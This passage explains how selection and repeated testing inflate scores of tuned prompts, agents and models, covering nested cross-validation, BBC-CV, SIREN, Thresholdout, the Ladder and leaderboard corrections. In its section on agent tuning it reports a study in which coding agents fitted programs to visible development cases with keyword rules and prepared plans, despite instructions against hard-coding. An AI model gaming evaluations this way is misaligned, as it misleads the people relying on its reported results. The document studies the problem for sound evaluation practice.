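The builder reports the average from step 5. The winning average in step 3 is inflated, but each outer score comes from 40 cases that had no influence on the choice of setting. Cawley and Talbot treated this procedure as the proper one and measured the bias of the common shortcuts against it. The procedure takes 405 training runs before the final system is trained (20 settings × 4 inner parts × 5 outer parts, plus 5 retrainings). The five rounds may pick different settings, so the result describes the whole procedure of tuning and training, not any one setting. The reported average tends to be slightly pessimistic because each round trains on 160 cases and the final system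 trains on 200.

Prompts for a ready-made model need no training, so the procedure takes little extra computation. A builder who has already run twenty prompts on 200 cases can find the best prompt on 160 of them, look up its score on the other 40, and repeat this until each of the five parts has been held out once, all without further model calls. If every prompt has a true score of 50%, the held-out scores will average 50%, while the top score on all 200 cases will average 56.6%.

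The shortcut fails if someone wrote the later prompts after studying results on all 200 cases, because those prompts then depend on the cases held out for testing. To avoid this, each outer round would have to repeat the whole search, including writing the prompts. Van der Goot similarly warns that ordinary cross-validation can still overfit the development set in each split if tuning, checkpoint selection and error analysis all use it. For a long search by an automatic optimizer, using a separate test set usually takes less compute than repeating the search in every round.

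### When an agent does the tuning

Coding agents can now run a whole search themselves. They read the failures, rewrite the program, submit it for scoring and try again. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had five coding agents each try to improve five working agent programs, for tasks including searching the web, doing office work and operating a computer from screenshots. Each of the 25 runs had 10 to 50 development cases and at most five accepted submissions. For each run, the study selected the submission with the best development score and ran both it and the original program on 25 to 100 test cases from the same pool.

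On average, the winners gained 13.1 points on the development cases and 1.8 points on the test cases. In nine runs, the winner improved on the development cases but did worse on the test cases. The average test gain came entirely from BrowseComp, the web search benchmark, where the winners gained an average of 16 points. On the other four benchmarks together, they averaged 1.8 points worse than the programs they replaced. BrowseComp also had the largest development set, with 50 cases, but one benchmark isn't enough to establish that the set's size was the reason.

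Part of the gap came from luck in selection. In 19 of the 25 runs, the winner led the runner-up by at most one development case, and eight of those were ties, which the rules broke in favor of the earliest submission. On a benchmark with ten development cases, one case is worth ten points. The programs' results also varied a great deal between runs. On PinchBench, the office-work benchmark, repeated measurements of the unmodified program on the same test cases had a standard deviation of 20.8 points, so the gain measured in any single run there is very uncertain.

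The other part was real fitting to the visible cases. Wang and colleagues found 14 runs in which the coding agent had specialized the program to those cases. On PinchBench, two coding agents added rules that recognized keywords from the visible kinds of task and applied a prepared plan for each kind. One of these programs gained 59.4 points on the development cases and lost 15.1 on the test cases. The instructions prohibited hard-coding the development cases, but the prepared plans had much the same effect. The formulas for selection bias don't cover this kind of fitting.

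AgentSWE also includes ten tasks in which the coding agent builds a program from a written description and two example cases. Eleven runs on these tasks finished with development scores of at least 90 out of 100 but averaged 9.9 on the test cases. That gap is a less direct measure of overfitting, because the researchers deliberately wrote test cases for requirements in the description that the examples left out.

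The same problem appeared earlier in work on MLE-bench, a benchmark in which agents enter past Kaggle data science competitions. Toledo and colleagues (2025) compared choosing an agent's final solution by its validation score with choosing it by its test score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing by test score raised the share of medal-winning results by 9 to 13 percentage points. Real competitors can't see test scores when they choose, so the figure shows how much choosing by validation score lowers the medal rate. It is probably an overestimate, because the best of many test scores is partly due to luck.

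Earlier agents of this kind divided the data themselves, wrote their own evaluation code and reported their own scores. A favorable division could make a poor solution look good, and a bug could give it a perfect score that no later solution could beat. Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed these choices from their agent, AIRA2. They divided the available labelled data once, at random, and used the same division in every run:

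- The agent trained its models on 80% of the data.
- A separate program scored each solution on another 10% and returned only the score, so the agent never saw the labels.
- The last 10% served only to choose the final solution after the search had ended.

The measure of success was percentile rank, the agent's position on the competition's leaderboard, where 100 is first place. With the new procedure, the average rank was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. When agents evaluated themselves, the average was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, so two more days of search brought no improvement. The table of results implies an advantage of 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72, though the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. AIRA2 gained this advantage despite giving up a fifth of its training data.

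Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorization of the data, caused the decline that earlier researchers called overfitting. Test results kept improving when they chose the final solution by its score on the 10% of the data that the search used. If the search had been fitting solutions to that data, those results should have worsened over time. Choosing by the score on the untouched 10% made only a marginal difference.

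The argument is good evidence against memorization in these runs, but it doesn't show which part of the procedure helped, because the comparison changed the fixed division, the hidden labels, the outside scoring and the separate selection data at once. Only the separate selection data was tested on its own, and it made little difference. It may make more difference where labelled cases are scarce. Kaggle competitions often supply thousands, and a search that relies on ten or twenty can gain much more from luck. The researchers expect that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing time.

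### Freezing the system and keeping the log

Freezing a system means that nothing in it can change between choosing it and testing it. Wang and colleagues recorded each finished program and its software environment, then checked before testing that both were unchanged. A system that calls a commercial model should also specify the model's dated version, as Lumer and colleagues do, because the provider may switch a general name to a different model.

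AIRA2's evaluation program computed test scores throughout the search but hid them from both the agents and the program directing them. People are harder to isolate from test results. If a developer reads the failed test cases and then improves the prompt, those cases have become development data. For this reason, van der Goot argues that error analysis should use the development set. He also thinks that test labels should normally be hidden from participants, as they are in many organized competitions.

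Lumer and colleagues published a log of their search that other builders could copy. The table below shows its main columns. Each new candidate changed one of the two prompts of an earlier candidate, and "runs used" is the number of times the optimizer had run the agent by then.

| Candidate | Made from | Runs used | Development score | Prompt changed | Words in both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
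| 0 (original) | – | 0 | 0.672 | – | 1,069 |
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 0.725 | researcher | 1,754 |
| 2 | 1 | 90 | 0.795 | orchestrator | 2,535 |
| 3 | 2 | 120 | 0.867 | researcher | 3,068 |
| 4 (chosen) | 2 | 156 | 0.874 | orchestrator | 3,611 |
| 5 | 4 | 186 | 0.805 | researcher | 4,039 |
| 6 | 4 | 216 | 0.840 | orchestrator | 4,336 |

A reader can see that there were seven candidates and that the winner led by only 0.007. On the test set, the per-question change in score from the original prompt to the winner had a standard deviation of about 0.32. If score changes on the development questions varied as much, the difference between two prompts' mean scores on 24 questions would have a standard error of about 0.065. The choice between candidates 3 and 4 was therefore close to a coin toss.

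A complete log should also contain proposals the optimizer dropped before full scoring, crashed runs, random seeds, and every use of the test set. The results for each case are particularly useful because they show how often candidates disagree, which the builder needs for the formulas. The log should include the full text of each prompt too. When Lumer and colleagues read the winning prompt, they found that nearly half of it was a list of training questions with their answers.

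The winner's gain over the original prompt was 0.202 on the development set and 0.079 on the test set. The winner scored 0.093 higher on the development set than on the test set, while the original prompt scored 0.030 lower. Most of the overstatement therefore came from the winner's high development score, and about a quarter came from the original prompt's low one. Repeating the search with two other random seeds gave development gains of 0.290 and 0.147 and test gains of 0.130 and 0.112. All three searches improved the prompt, but the development set overstated the average gain by a factor of two.

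Lumer and colleagues attribute the inflated gain to selecting a winner on few questions with a noisy judge, rather than to the list of memorized answers. They ran the original and winning prompts on the 24 training questions whose answers GEPA could have memorized. The gain was 0.090, close to the test gain and well below 0.202. With only 24 questions, however, the margin of error is about 0.13, so this experiment alone can't exclude a gain of 0.202.

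The split is better evidence that the list of memorized answers probably did not raise the development score, because the answers concerned training topics and no development question shared a topic with them. Selection luck remains the most likely explanation. If all seven prompts had been equally good, the formula for correlated errors would predict an excess of about 0.06 in the winner's score, which is the right order of magnitude. Lumer and colleagues did not test this explanation directly by using more development questions or repeating the judge's scoring.

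They could have reduced the problem by moving 100 of the 500 test questions, by whole topics, to the development set. The margin of error on the test gain would have widened only from about 0.028 to 0.031, while the standard error of a comparison between two prompts during the search would have fallen from about 0.065 to 0.029. Scoring seven candidates on another 100 questions would have taken 700 more runs of the agent. That is nearly three times the 240 runs in the search, but fewer than the 1,000 needed to run the original and winning prompts on the test set.

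## Reporting the score of a tuned system

After a search, a builder can make two different claims about the result. The *frozen-system claim* is that this prompt, with this version of the model, gets about 52% of new cases right. The *procedure claim* is that anyone who tunes like this with a budget of B, and uses whatever the tuner returns, can expect about 52% on average. B may be a number of trials, hours of computing or, in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes).

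The company that answers letters will use one particular prompt, so it needs the frozen-system claim. Someone recommending a prompt optimizer needs the procedure claim, because readers will run the optimizer on their own data and get different prompts. Each of the three GEPA searches by Lumer and colleagues supports a claim about one winning prompt. Their average test gain, 0.107, is only a rough estimate of what the optimizer achieves, because there were just three searches and they differed only in random seed.

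Zhang and colleagues define the procedure's score as an average over new cases, the tuner's randomness, and the development sets the builder might have drawn. A single search uses one development set and one run of the tuner, no matter how many test cases the builder then scores the system on.

### What each method measures

A single run on an untouched test set supports the claim about the frozen system, but it requires labelled cases that the builder can't use for anything else. The run provides only one data point for the claim about the tuning procedure.

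A builder with no cases to spare can use **repeated splits** of the development results, a variation on the nested procedure for ready-made prompts. The builder divides the 200 cases at random into two halves, picks the best of the twenty prompts on one half, and scores it on the other, then repeats this about ten times and averages the scores. The average estimates the score to expect from choosing the best of these twenty prompts on 100 cases, not the score of any one prompt.

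Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, proposed a variant called bootstrap bias-corrected cross-validation, or BBC-CV:

1. Make a table with a row for each case and a column for each candidate, using only results on cases that the candidate did not train on.
2. Draw rows at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the table. Some rows will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
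3. Find the candidate with the best score on the drawn rows.
4. Record that candidate's score on the rows left out of the draw.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few hundred times and average the recorded scores.

For the twenty equally good prompts, the result averages 50%, with no inflation. The method saves the most computation when candidates need training. With twenty classifier settings and five parts, BBC-CV needs only the 100 training runs of an ordinary cross-validation, while the nested version described earlier needs 405. Tsamardinos and colleagues report that BBC-CV estimated the bias about as accurately as the nested version. They also cite earlier work on real data sets with fewer than 100 cases, where the uncorrected score was frequently 5 to 10 points too high on AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases.

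Like nested cross-validation, BBC-CV gives evidence about a method rather than one trained model. Tsamardinos and colleagues note that students often ask which of the models trained during cross-validation to use, and the answer is none of them. BBC-CV and the nested shortcut for prompts both fail if the later prompts depend on results for all 200 cases.

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed publishing a curve in place of a single score. The curve shows the expected best validation score for each number of trials, up to the number the researcher ran. One example compared logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with a neural network at rating the sentiment of sentences, using 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected score up to about ten trials, and the network had the higher score beyond that. The curve also showed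 that the network needed about 16 trials to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5%.

A researcher can compute the curve from trials already run. After N random trials, the chance that the best of n further trials scores v or less is roughly the fraction of the N scores at or below v, raised to the power n. These chances give the expected best score. Suppose three trials scored 50%, 52% and 57%. For n = 2, the chances of a best score of 50%, 52% and 57% are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so the expected best score is 54.6%.

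This estimate is somewhat low because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), a reply to Dodge and colleagues, defines the target as the average highest score among n independent draws. An unbiased estimate of that target uses only pairs of different trials. The three possible pairs have best scores of 52%, 57% and 57%, which average 55.3%.

A more serious limitation is that the curve shows the best validation score, which is inflated by luck. For the twenty equally good prompts, it would still rise from 50% to 56.6%. The curve is useful for comparing budgets, but it doesn't predict performance on new cases. It also assumes that trials are independent random draws, so it doesn't apply to an optimizer that learns from earlier trials.

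The table compares the methods for a builder who has scored twenty prompts on 200 development cases.

| Method | What the number estimates | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| One untouched test set | The frozen system's score | New labelled cases |
| Repeated splits | The rule "best of these twenty on 100 cases" | None |
| BBC-CV | The rule "best of these twenty", chosen on resampled cases | None |
| Curve of expected best score | The top development score after n trials, luck included | None |
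| Repeating the whole search | The procedure, including how it generates prompts | A full search, and ideally new development cases, each time |

### The baseline needs the same budget

A paper that proposes a new method usually compares it with a baseline, such as an older method or an untuned prompt. If the new method gets more tuning than the baseline, the comparison partly measures the effect of the extra tuning.

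An untouched test set does not correct for tuning one system more than another. Suppose a new method and a baseline are equally good, and the true scores of the prompts for each have a standard deviation of 2 points. By the earlier formulas, the prompt that scores best out of twenty on 200 development cases has a true score 1.8 points above that of an average prompt. If the researcher chooses the new method's prompt this way and gives the baseline an average prompt, the new method will lead by 1.8 points on test data. The lead is real, but tuning the baseline the same way would remove it. Dodge and colleagues cite language-model experiments by Melis and colleagues as evidence that heavier tuning alone sometimes accounts for a published improvement.

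Comparing development scores also favors the system that was tuned over more candidates. Zhang and colleagues simulated two systems on 500 cases, with every candidate having the same true score of about 60%. System B always reported the best of three candidates. When system A also had three, its score was 1.5 points too high and it beat B 48% of the time. With 50 candidates, A's score was 4.0 points too high and it won 94% of the time. The formula for correlated errors predicts nearly the same inflation, 1.6 and 4.3 points.

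Sometimes no single computing budget allows a fair comparison, because the best method changes with the budget. Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of representing words in a sentiment classifier. With less than two hours of computing, fixed word vectors gave the best expected validation score. Between about six hours and a day, the best choice was ELMo, a pretrained language model, with its parameters left unchanged. With ten days, it was better to train ELMo further on the task. An earlier study had concluded that leaving ELMo unchanged was preferable, but these results support that only for the middle range of budgets. Researchers can avoid picking a budget that favors one method by publishing a curve of expected validation score against budget for each method.

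The count of trials should include choices that people don't usually think of as tuning. Sauer argues that preprocessing steps, such as selecting or transforming variables, are hyperparameters of the whole pipeline. If the inventors of a method try five ways of cleaning the data and keep the one that suits their method best, they have used five trials and should try the same five with the baseline. Expertise is harder to equalize, because the inventors know which settings of their own method are worth trying.

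### How SIREN works

Zhang and colleagues designed a reporting method, SIREN, for prompt searches that have already finished. It uses repeated splits, but replaces the choice of a single winner with a set of weights:

1. Run the tuner on its own development cases. Keep a shortlist of the prompts it produced and freeze it.
2. Score every prompt on the shortlist on a separate pool of cases.
3. Divide the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
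4. Turn the prompts' scores on the scoring half into weights with the softmax function, which gives prompt k a weight proportional to e^(s_k/τ). Here s_k is the prompt's score between 0 and 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature.
5. Average the prompts' scores on the held-out half, using these weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for ten random splits and average the ten results.
7. Calculate an interval with a multiplier bootstrap.

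The bootstrap in step 7 first calculates how much each case contributed to the final estimate, through the held-out scores and through its effect on the weights. It subtracts the average contribution from each case's contribution, multiplies each result by a random draw from the standard normal distribution and adds up the products. The spread of 2,000 such sums gives the interval. This avoids rerunning the tuner or repeating the splits, and in one simulation it took 7.5 milliseconds, compared with 281 for resampling the cases. Across simulations with different pool sizes and shortlists, the 95% intervals contained SIREN's target 93.9% to 95.9% of the time.

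The target is the average score when a builder picks one prompt from the shortlist at random, with the softmax weights as probabilities. Most builders instead deploy the highest-scoring prompt, and this difference greatly affects the results.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN in the MMLU-Pro experiments mentioned earlier, which covered 176 combinations of two subjects, two tuners, eleven models and four token budgets. The tuners were random search, with a shortlist of ten prompts, and DSPy, a toolkit for optimizing prompts and programs built on language models, with a shortlist of six. Each search used 100 questions, and the evaluation pools had roughly 1,000 or more. For each combination, they calculated a reference value by applying SIREN's softmax rule to 100,000 random splits of the same scores.

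The table shows how many percentage points each method's average was above or below that reference. "Maximum" is the top prompt's score on the whole pool. The two split columns show how the top prompt on one half scored on the other.

| Questions and tuner | Maximum | One split | Ten splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
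| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

SIREN also agreed with the reference in 167 of the 176 combinations about whether the tuned system beat the default prompt, compared with 109 for the maximum.

### How much of the excess was luck

Much of the first column comes from the reference rather than the winner's curse. At a temperature of 1, softmax weights prompts almost equally. A prompt that scores 5 points higher than another gets e^0.05, or 1.05, times its weight. In a shortlist of ten, a prompt that leads the other nine by 5 points gets a weight of 10.5%, compared with 10% under equal weighting. The softmax average exceeds the plain average by roughly the variance of the scores divided by the temperature. For scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, that is 0.0025, or a quarter of a point.

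The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and the highest score will exceed it whenever the best prompt really is better than the average one. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, with random search and the smallest budget. Its best prompt scored 32.4% and the reference was 21.3%, so the apparent bias was 11 points. When the researchers chose the prompt on half the questions and scored it on the other half, it averaged 32.3% over ten splits, so almost all of the 11 points was a real advantage over the other prompts.

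The split columns can also be used to separate real advantage from luck for all the results, because a held-out score doesn't include the luck of the selection. Averaged over the four rows, the maximum is 1.85 points above the reference, the single-split score is 0.82 above and the ten-split score is 1.04 above. About half of the excess was therefore a real advantage. The ten-split figure is more reliable, since splitting about 1,000 questions only once can easily produce a held-out half that is easy or hard enough to shift the score by a point.

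The difference between the maximum and the ten-split average is 0.7 to 0.9 points in every row. This difference probably overstates the effect of luck a little, because a choice based on half the questions is less accurate than one based on all of them. Its size is plausible, since the formula from the earlier section would give 0.8 to 1.1 points for shortlists of six and ten if equally good prompts disagreed on 10% of the questions.

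Zhang and colleagues made their own separation in an appendix by comparing each method with a target that matched its way of choosing a prompt. Against that target, the maximum was only 0.22 points too high, and it was right about the default prompt in 165 of 176 combinations, as often as SIREN. But this check can miss luck, because it draws new samples of questions from the existing table of scores and treats each chosen prompt's score in the whole table as its true score. If a prompt with a true score of 50% happened to score 56% in the table, 56% would be used as its true score. The figure of 0.22 mainly reflects how often a new sample would pick a different prompt, so it does not show that the winner's curse was that small.

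The overstatement of 1.0 to 3.1 points quoted earlier is thus better read as somewhat under one point of luck plus the real advantage of the best prompt. When the pool is small, most of the overstatement is luck. Zhang and colleagues also chose among ten temperature settings for a program-writing model, using pools of 64 programming tasks. At the smaller budget, the maximum was 2.6 points above the reference, but the average over ten splits was 0.5 points below it, so choosing the top setting on 32 tasks gave no advantage.

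A builder using SIREN should choose a temperature that matches how the system will be deployed. At a temperature of 0.01, a 5-point lead multiplies a prompt's weight by 148, which is close to just choosing the best prompt. Such a low temperature makes the interval less reliable when the top prompts are nearly tied, because a few cases can then switch the choice from one prompt to another. In simulations with two close candidates, nominal 95% intervals for selecting only the top candidate contained their target as little as 89.8% of the time.

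For the frozen-system claim, SIREN isn't needed, because one test of the winner on the separate pool is enough.

### What to disclose

Readers can correct for selection only if they know what each set of cases was used for. Dodge and colleagues checked fifty randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a large conference on language processing, and found none that reported every item they recommend reporting.

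*Zuse* (Imam, 2026) sets a better example by listing every benchmark and its use during development in a table. The paper presents three models that read a document and give a probability for each of a fixed set of answers, in 27 European languages. Imam also used the main European benchmark, on which the largest model scores 87.5%, to select models, diagnose errors and plan later training runs. The abstract calls this benchmark a development set, so readers can tell that 87.5% is not a test score. According to the table, Imam froze the models before scoring them on three other benchmarks.

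The most useful disclosure concerns the 764-case test part of an English benchmark. Imam scored five versions of the largest model on it and recorded the results alongside decisions about which version to release. He concludes that "independence from selection cannot be claimed". He also gives the range of the five scores, 85.9% to 86.6%, so a reader can judge how much selection could have inflated the result. Picking the highest score could have raised the result by at most 0.7 points over the lowest, compared with a margin of error of 2.5 points. The released model scored 86.0%, so he evidently didn't just keep the top scorer.

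Imam also considers how selection can bias a confidence threshold. A company might let the model decide a case automatically only when its confidence is high enough to keep errors below 5%. A threshold chosen on the test part of the English benchmark gave an error rate of 8.9% on the development part. Imam keeps the training data secret and trained almost every configuration only once, so the results support claims about these particular models but provide little evidence about the training procedure.

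A report for the letter-answering company could look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Score of one frozen system on letters from new customers |
| System | Prompt 14 with a dated model version, both fixed before testing |
| Candidates tried | 20 prompts fully scored and 3 dropped early; full log attached |
| Choices made on the 200 development letters | Wording of the prompts, choice of the winner, confidence threshold |
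| Choices made on the test letters | None |
| Development score | 57.0%, inflated by selection |
| Test openings | One, with two systems scored |
| Test score | 52.0% of 500 letters, one per customer; 95% interval 47.6% to 56.4% |
| Baseline | Previous system, tuned over 20 prompts on the same 200 letters: 47.2% |
| Difference | 4.8 points; 95% interval 0.9 to 8.7; the systems disagreed on 100 letters |

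A test opening occurs whenever someone who can still change the system sees a test result. If a company revises the prompt after the first opening and tests again, it should report that there were two openings, give both scores, and label the second as possibly biased.

The confidence interval reported for a tuned system should be around its test score. Zhang and colleagues ran another simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 cases, and computed an ordinary 95% interval around the winner's score on the cases used to choose it. The interval contained the true score only 49% of the time, and in the remaining runs it was entirely above the true score.

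To make the procedure claim, the company would have to repeat the search on several development sets and report the average and the spread. A precise estimate takes many searches. Zhang and colleagues ran ten for one model, using five development sets with two seeds each, and the winning prompts averaged 35.2% on separate law questions. SIREN's softmax rule, applied to one of those searches, scored 34.7% on the same questions. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 3.0 points below the ten-search average to 1.9 points above it, so even ten searches were too few to establish that the two agreed to within a point.

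## Judging a score on a public leaderboard

A public leaderboard ranks systems from many developers by their scores on one shared test. Readers see the scores, but they can't tell how many candidates each developer tried or what the developer used the test for.

A leaderboard ranking can mislead even if nobody adapts to the test, because whoever comes first was probably somewhat lucky. Adaptive overfitting is a separate problem, which arises when developers see their scores, revise their systems and submit again.

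Repeated feedback can inflate a score far more than luck in the ranking. The earlier trick of combining random guesses by majority vote also works on a leaderboard that hides its answers, as long as it reports precise scores. If an entrant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses for 4,000 yes-or-no questions, the best list will score about 52.6%, but a majority vote of the lists that scored at least 50% will score about 61%. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, call this a boosting attack.

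### Limiting what the scores reveal

One defence is to let developers use the test set often but tell them little about it each time. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a program for this called Thresholdout. Developers can study the training set freely, but only the program can read the test set, or holdout. The organizer picks a threshold, an amount of random noise and a budget. For each system that a developer wants to check, the program does the following:

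1. It calculates the system's score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It compares the gap between them with the threshold, after adding noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training score.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score with noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
5. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, a developer whose system scores 80% in training and 78% on the holdout will usually get the answer 80%, and learns only that the two scores are close. If the system scores 95% in training and 78% on the holdout, the answer will be near 78%, and the query uses one unit of the budget. The noise ensures that changing any single holdout case would barely change the probability of any answer. Computer scientists devised this property, called differential privacy, to protect people whose records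 are in a database. Here it keeps developers from learning enough about individual cases to fit them.

Dwork and colleagues tested the program on artificial data with 10,000 variables, none related to the labels, and 10,000 cases in each set. A simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error in size, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. The chosen variables had chance correlations on the holdout of about 1.5 standard errors on average, and combining 500 of them was enough to add about 13 points, though each alone would add almost nothing.

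When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy was a valid estimate to within the 4-point threshold. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables were weakly related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

In theory, the number of systems that developers can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of the checks reveal overfitting. However, the constants in the proof make the required holdout very large. To have the theorem guarantee with 95% confidence that 1,000 answers are all within 5 points of the true score, while allowing up to ten checks to reveal overfitting, an organizer would need about 69 million holdout cases. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their experiment used much looser ones.

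Blum and Hardt proposed a simpler rule for competitions, where entrants mainly need to know their best score so far. Their Ladder handles each submission in this way:

1. Score the submission on the hidden cases without showing the result.
2. Compare it with the entrant's best released score.
3. If it is higher by more than a fixed margin, round it to a multiple of that margin and release it as the new best.
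4. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

With a margin of one point and a released score of 70%, a submission that scores 70.9% leaves the displayed score at 70%, while one that scores 71.6% changes it to 72%. The displayed score can rise at most about a hundred times, however many submissions the entrant makes, which limits what the entrant can learn about the hidden answers. The rule also defeats the boosting attack. Among 1,000 lists of random guesses, only seven or eight on average will beat every earlier list, and fewer will by the required margin. The entrant can therefore identify only a handful of lucky lists to combine, instead of about 500.

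On an ordinary leaderboard, the boosting attack produces an error that grows as √(k/n) for k submissions and n hidden cases. The Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which hardly grows with k. But this guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 cases, it limits the error only to about 22 points, even with the best margin.

Blum and Hardt simulated an attack with 4,000 hidden labels, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. The Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Its final score was inflated no more than luck among random submissions would explain, while the usual method at Kaggle, the company that hosts the data science competitions mentioned earlier, heavily overstated the score.

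They also applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The rankings barely changed. Among the top ten, two entries swapped places on the final leaderboard and three changed places on the public one. An organizer could have used the Ladder without disrupting the contest, though this competition had shown little overfitting without it.

The Ladder is vulnerable to entrants with several accounts, since each account receives its own feedback. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. No feedback rule can remove all the luck from the ranking. Blum and Hardt prove that when k systems are scored on n hidden cases, an error of order √(log k/n) is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the entrants fix all the systems in advance.

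### Less overfitting than researchers feared

Hardt and Recht explain in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that reusing test data invalidates the statistical guarantees of a holdout set. How wrong the scores then become is an empirical question. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), by the group that designed Thresholdout, cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting.

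Kaggle's competitions allow a direct check because the company divides each test set in two. Entrants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and Kaggle uses the private part for the final ranking. If entrants have fitted the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones. Roelofs and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale in 2019 and, according to Schneider and colleagues, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that public rankings were also a remarkably good guide to private rankings, and that such results deeply surprised its authors.

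In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures that researchers had used for years to choose models. They followed the original selection process as closely as they could, but accuracy was 4 to 10 points lower on the new images for a broad range of models. Their larger study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), found drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

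These drops look like the result of overfitting, but the ranking of the models points to another cause. If years of reuse had inflated the scores, the best performers on the old test should have lost much of their lead on the new one. In fact the order hardly changed, and the leads grew. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and on ImageNet with about 1.1. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models coped badly with the change. (The next section returns to the cause of the drop.)

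A preserved ranking can't rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score equally, but a large effect of this kind is unlikely. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. If researchers picked the top scorer on this test set from 1,000 independent classifiers, each with a true score of 90%, its score would be only about one point too high. A sequential search could inflate the score more, but it would have to exploit the test set very efficiently to produce a 10-point drop.

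Researchers have proposed several reasons why reuse did so little harm. One is that models tend to make similar predictions, as Mania and colleagues documented. If any two of the 1,000 classifiers disagreed on 4% of the images, the inflation would fall to about half a point. The number of classes may also matter. ImageNet has a thousand, and Schneider and colleagues cite theoretical work by Feldman and others showing that test reuse causes less overfitting when there are many classes.

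Blum and Hardt suggest that ordinary research habits also limit how much scores are inflated. A researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder.

This evidence is reassuring about image classifiers and Kaggle contests, but it applies only partly to language models. Many language-model benchmarks have a few hundred tasks, and some have only 50, so luck in selection can inflate their scores far more than on CIFAR-10. Kaggle hides the answers and limits how often entrants can submit, but anyone can download a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified and run it privately as often as they like. Automated search can also fit a small set of cases quickly, as the coding agents in the AgentSWE experiments did with at most five submissions per run.

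The results on rankings also come from models that differed widely in quality, so they are of little use for judging near ties. Blum and Hardt examined the top ten entries on the photo competition's public leaderboard, using the 8,400 private cases. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only two of the nine runners-up differed significantly from the leader.

### Correcting the leader's score

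The earlier formulas assume that a builder knows roughly how good the candidates are and how often they disagree. If a leaderboard publishes every system's result on every task, its readers can estimate the luck from those results instead. Xu and colleagues, whose estimates for 14 benchmarks appeared in the first section, call their method the Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report, or RULER. It simulates smaller versions of the benchmark:

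1. From the N tasks, draw m tasks at random with replacement, where m is N raised to the power 0.9. For 500 tasks, m is 268.
2. Rank all the systems on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the winner and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because scores on fewer tasks are noisier, and subtract the result from the leader's published score.

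Statisticians call this an *m-out-of-N bootstrap*. An ordinary bootstrap draws N tasks, but it treats the leader's whole observed lead as real when part of it is luck. The leader then wins too many of the simulated rankings, and the estimate of the inflation is too low. Drawing only m tasks, fewer than N, adds noise that hides small leads. If m is too small, the noise also hides real leads, and the correction becomes too large.

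Xu and colleagues simulated two models on 500 tasks. When the true scores were 50% and 50.5%, the worse model came first 43% of the time. The winner's score was 1.23 points too high on average before RULER corrected it and 0.22 points too high afterwards. When the true scores were 50% and 60%, the better model almost always won, so the winner's score was barely inflated, but RULER still subtracted about 0.18 points.

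The table shows results for six of the 14 benchmarks. The last column shows how many systems have ranks that can't be clearly separated from the leader's using the tasks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Adjusted score | Systems in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing software | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | repairing software | 395 | 14 | 44.3 | 43.4 | 4 |
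| Tau2 Airline | customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| WildBench v2 | users' requests | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |
| LiveBench (one part) | following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |

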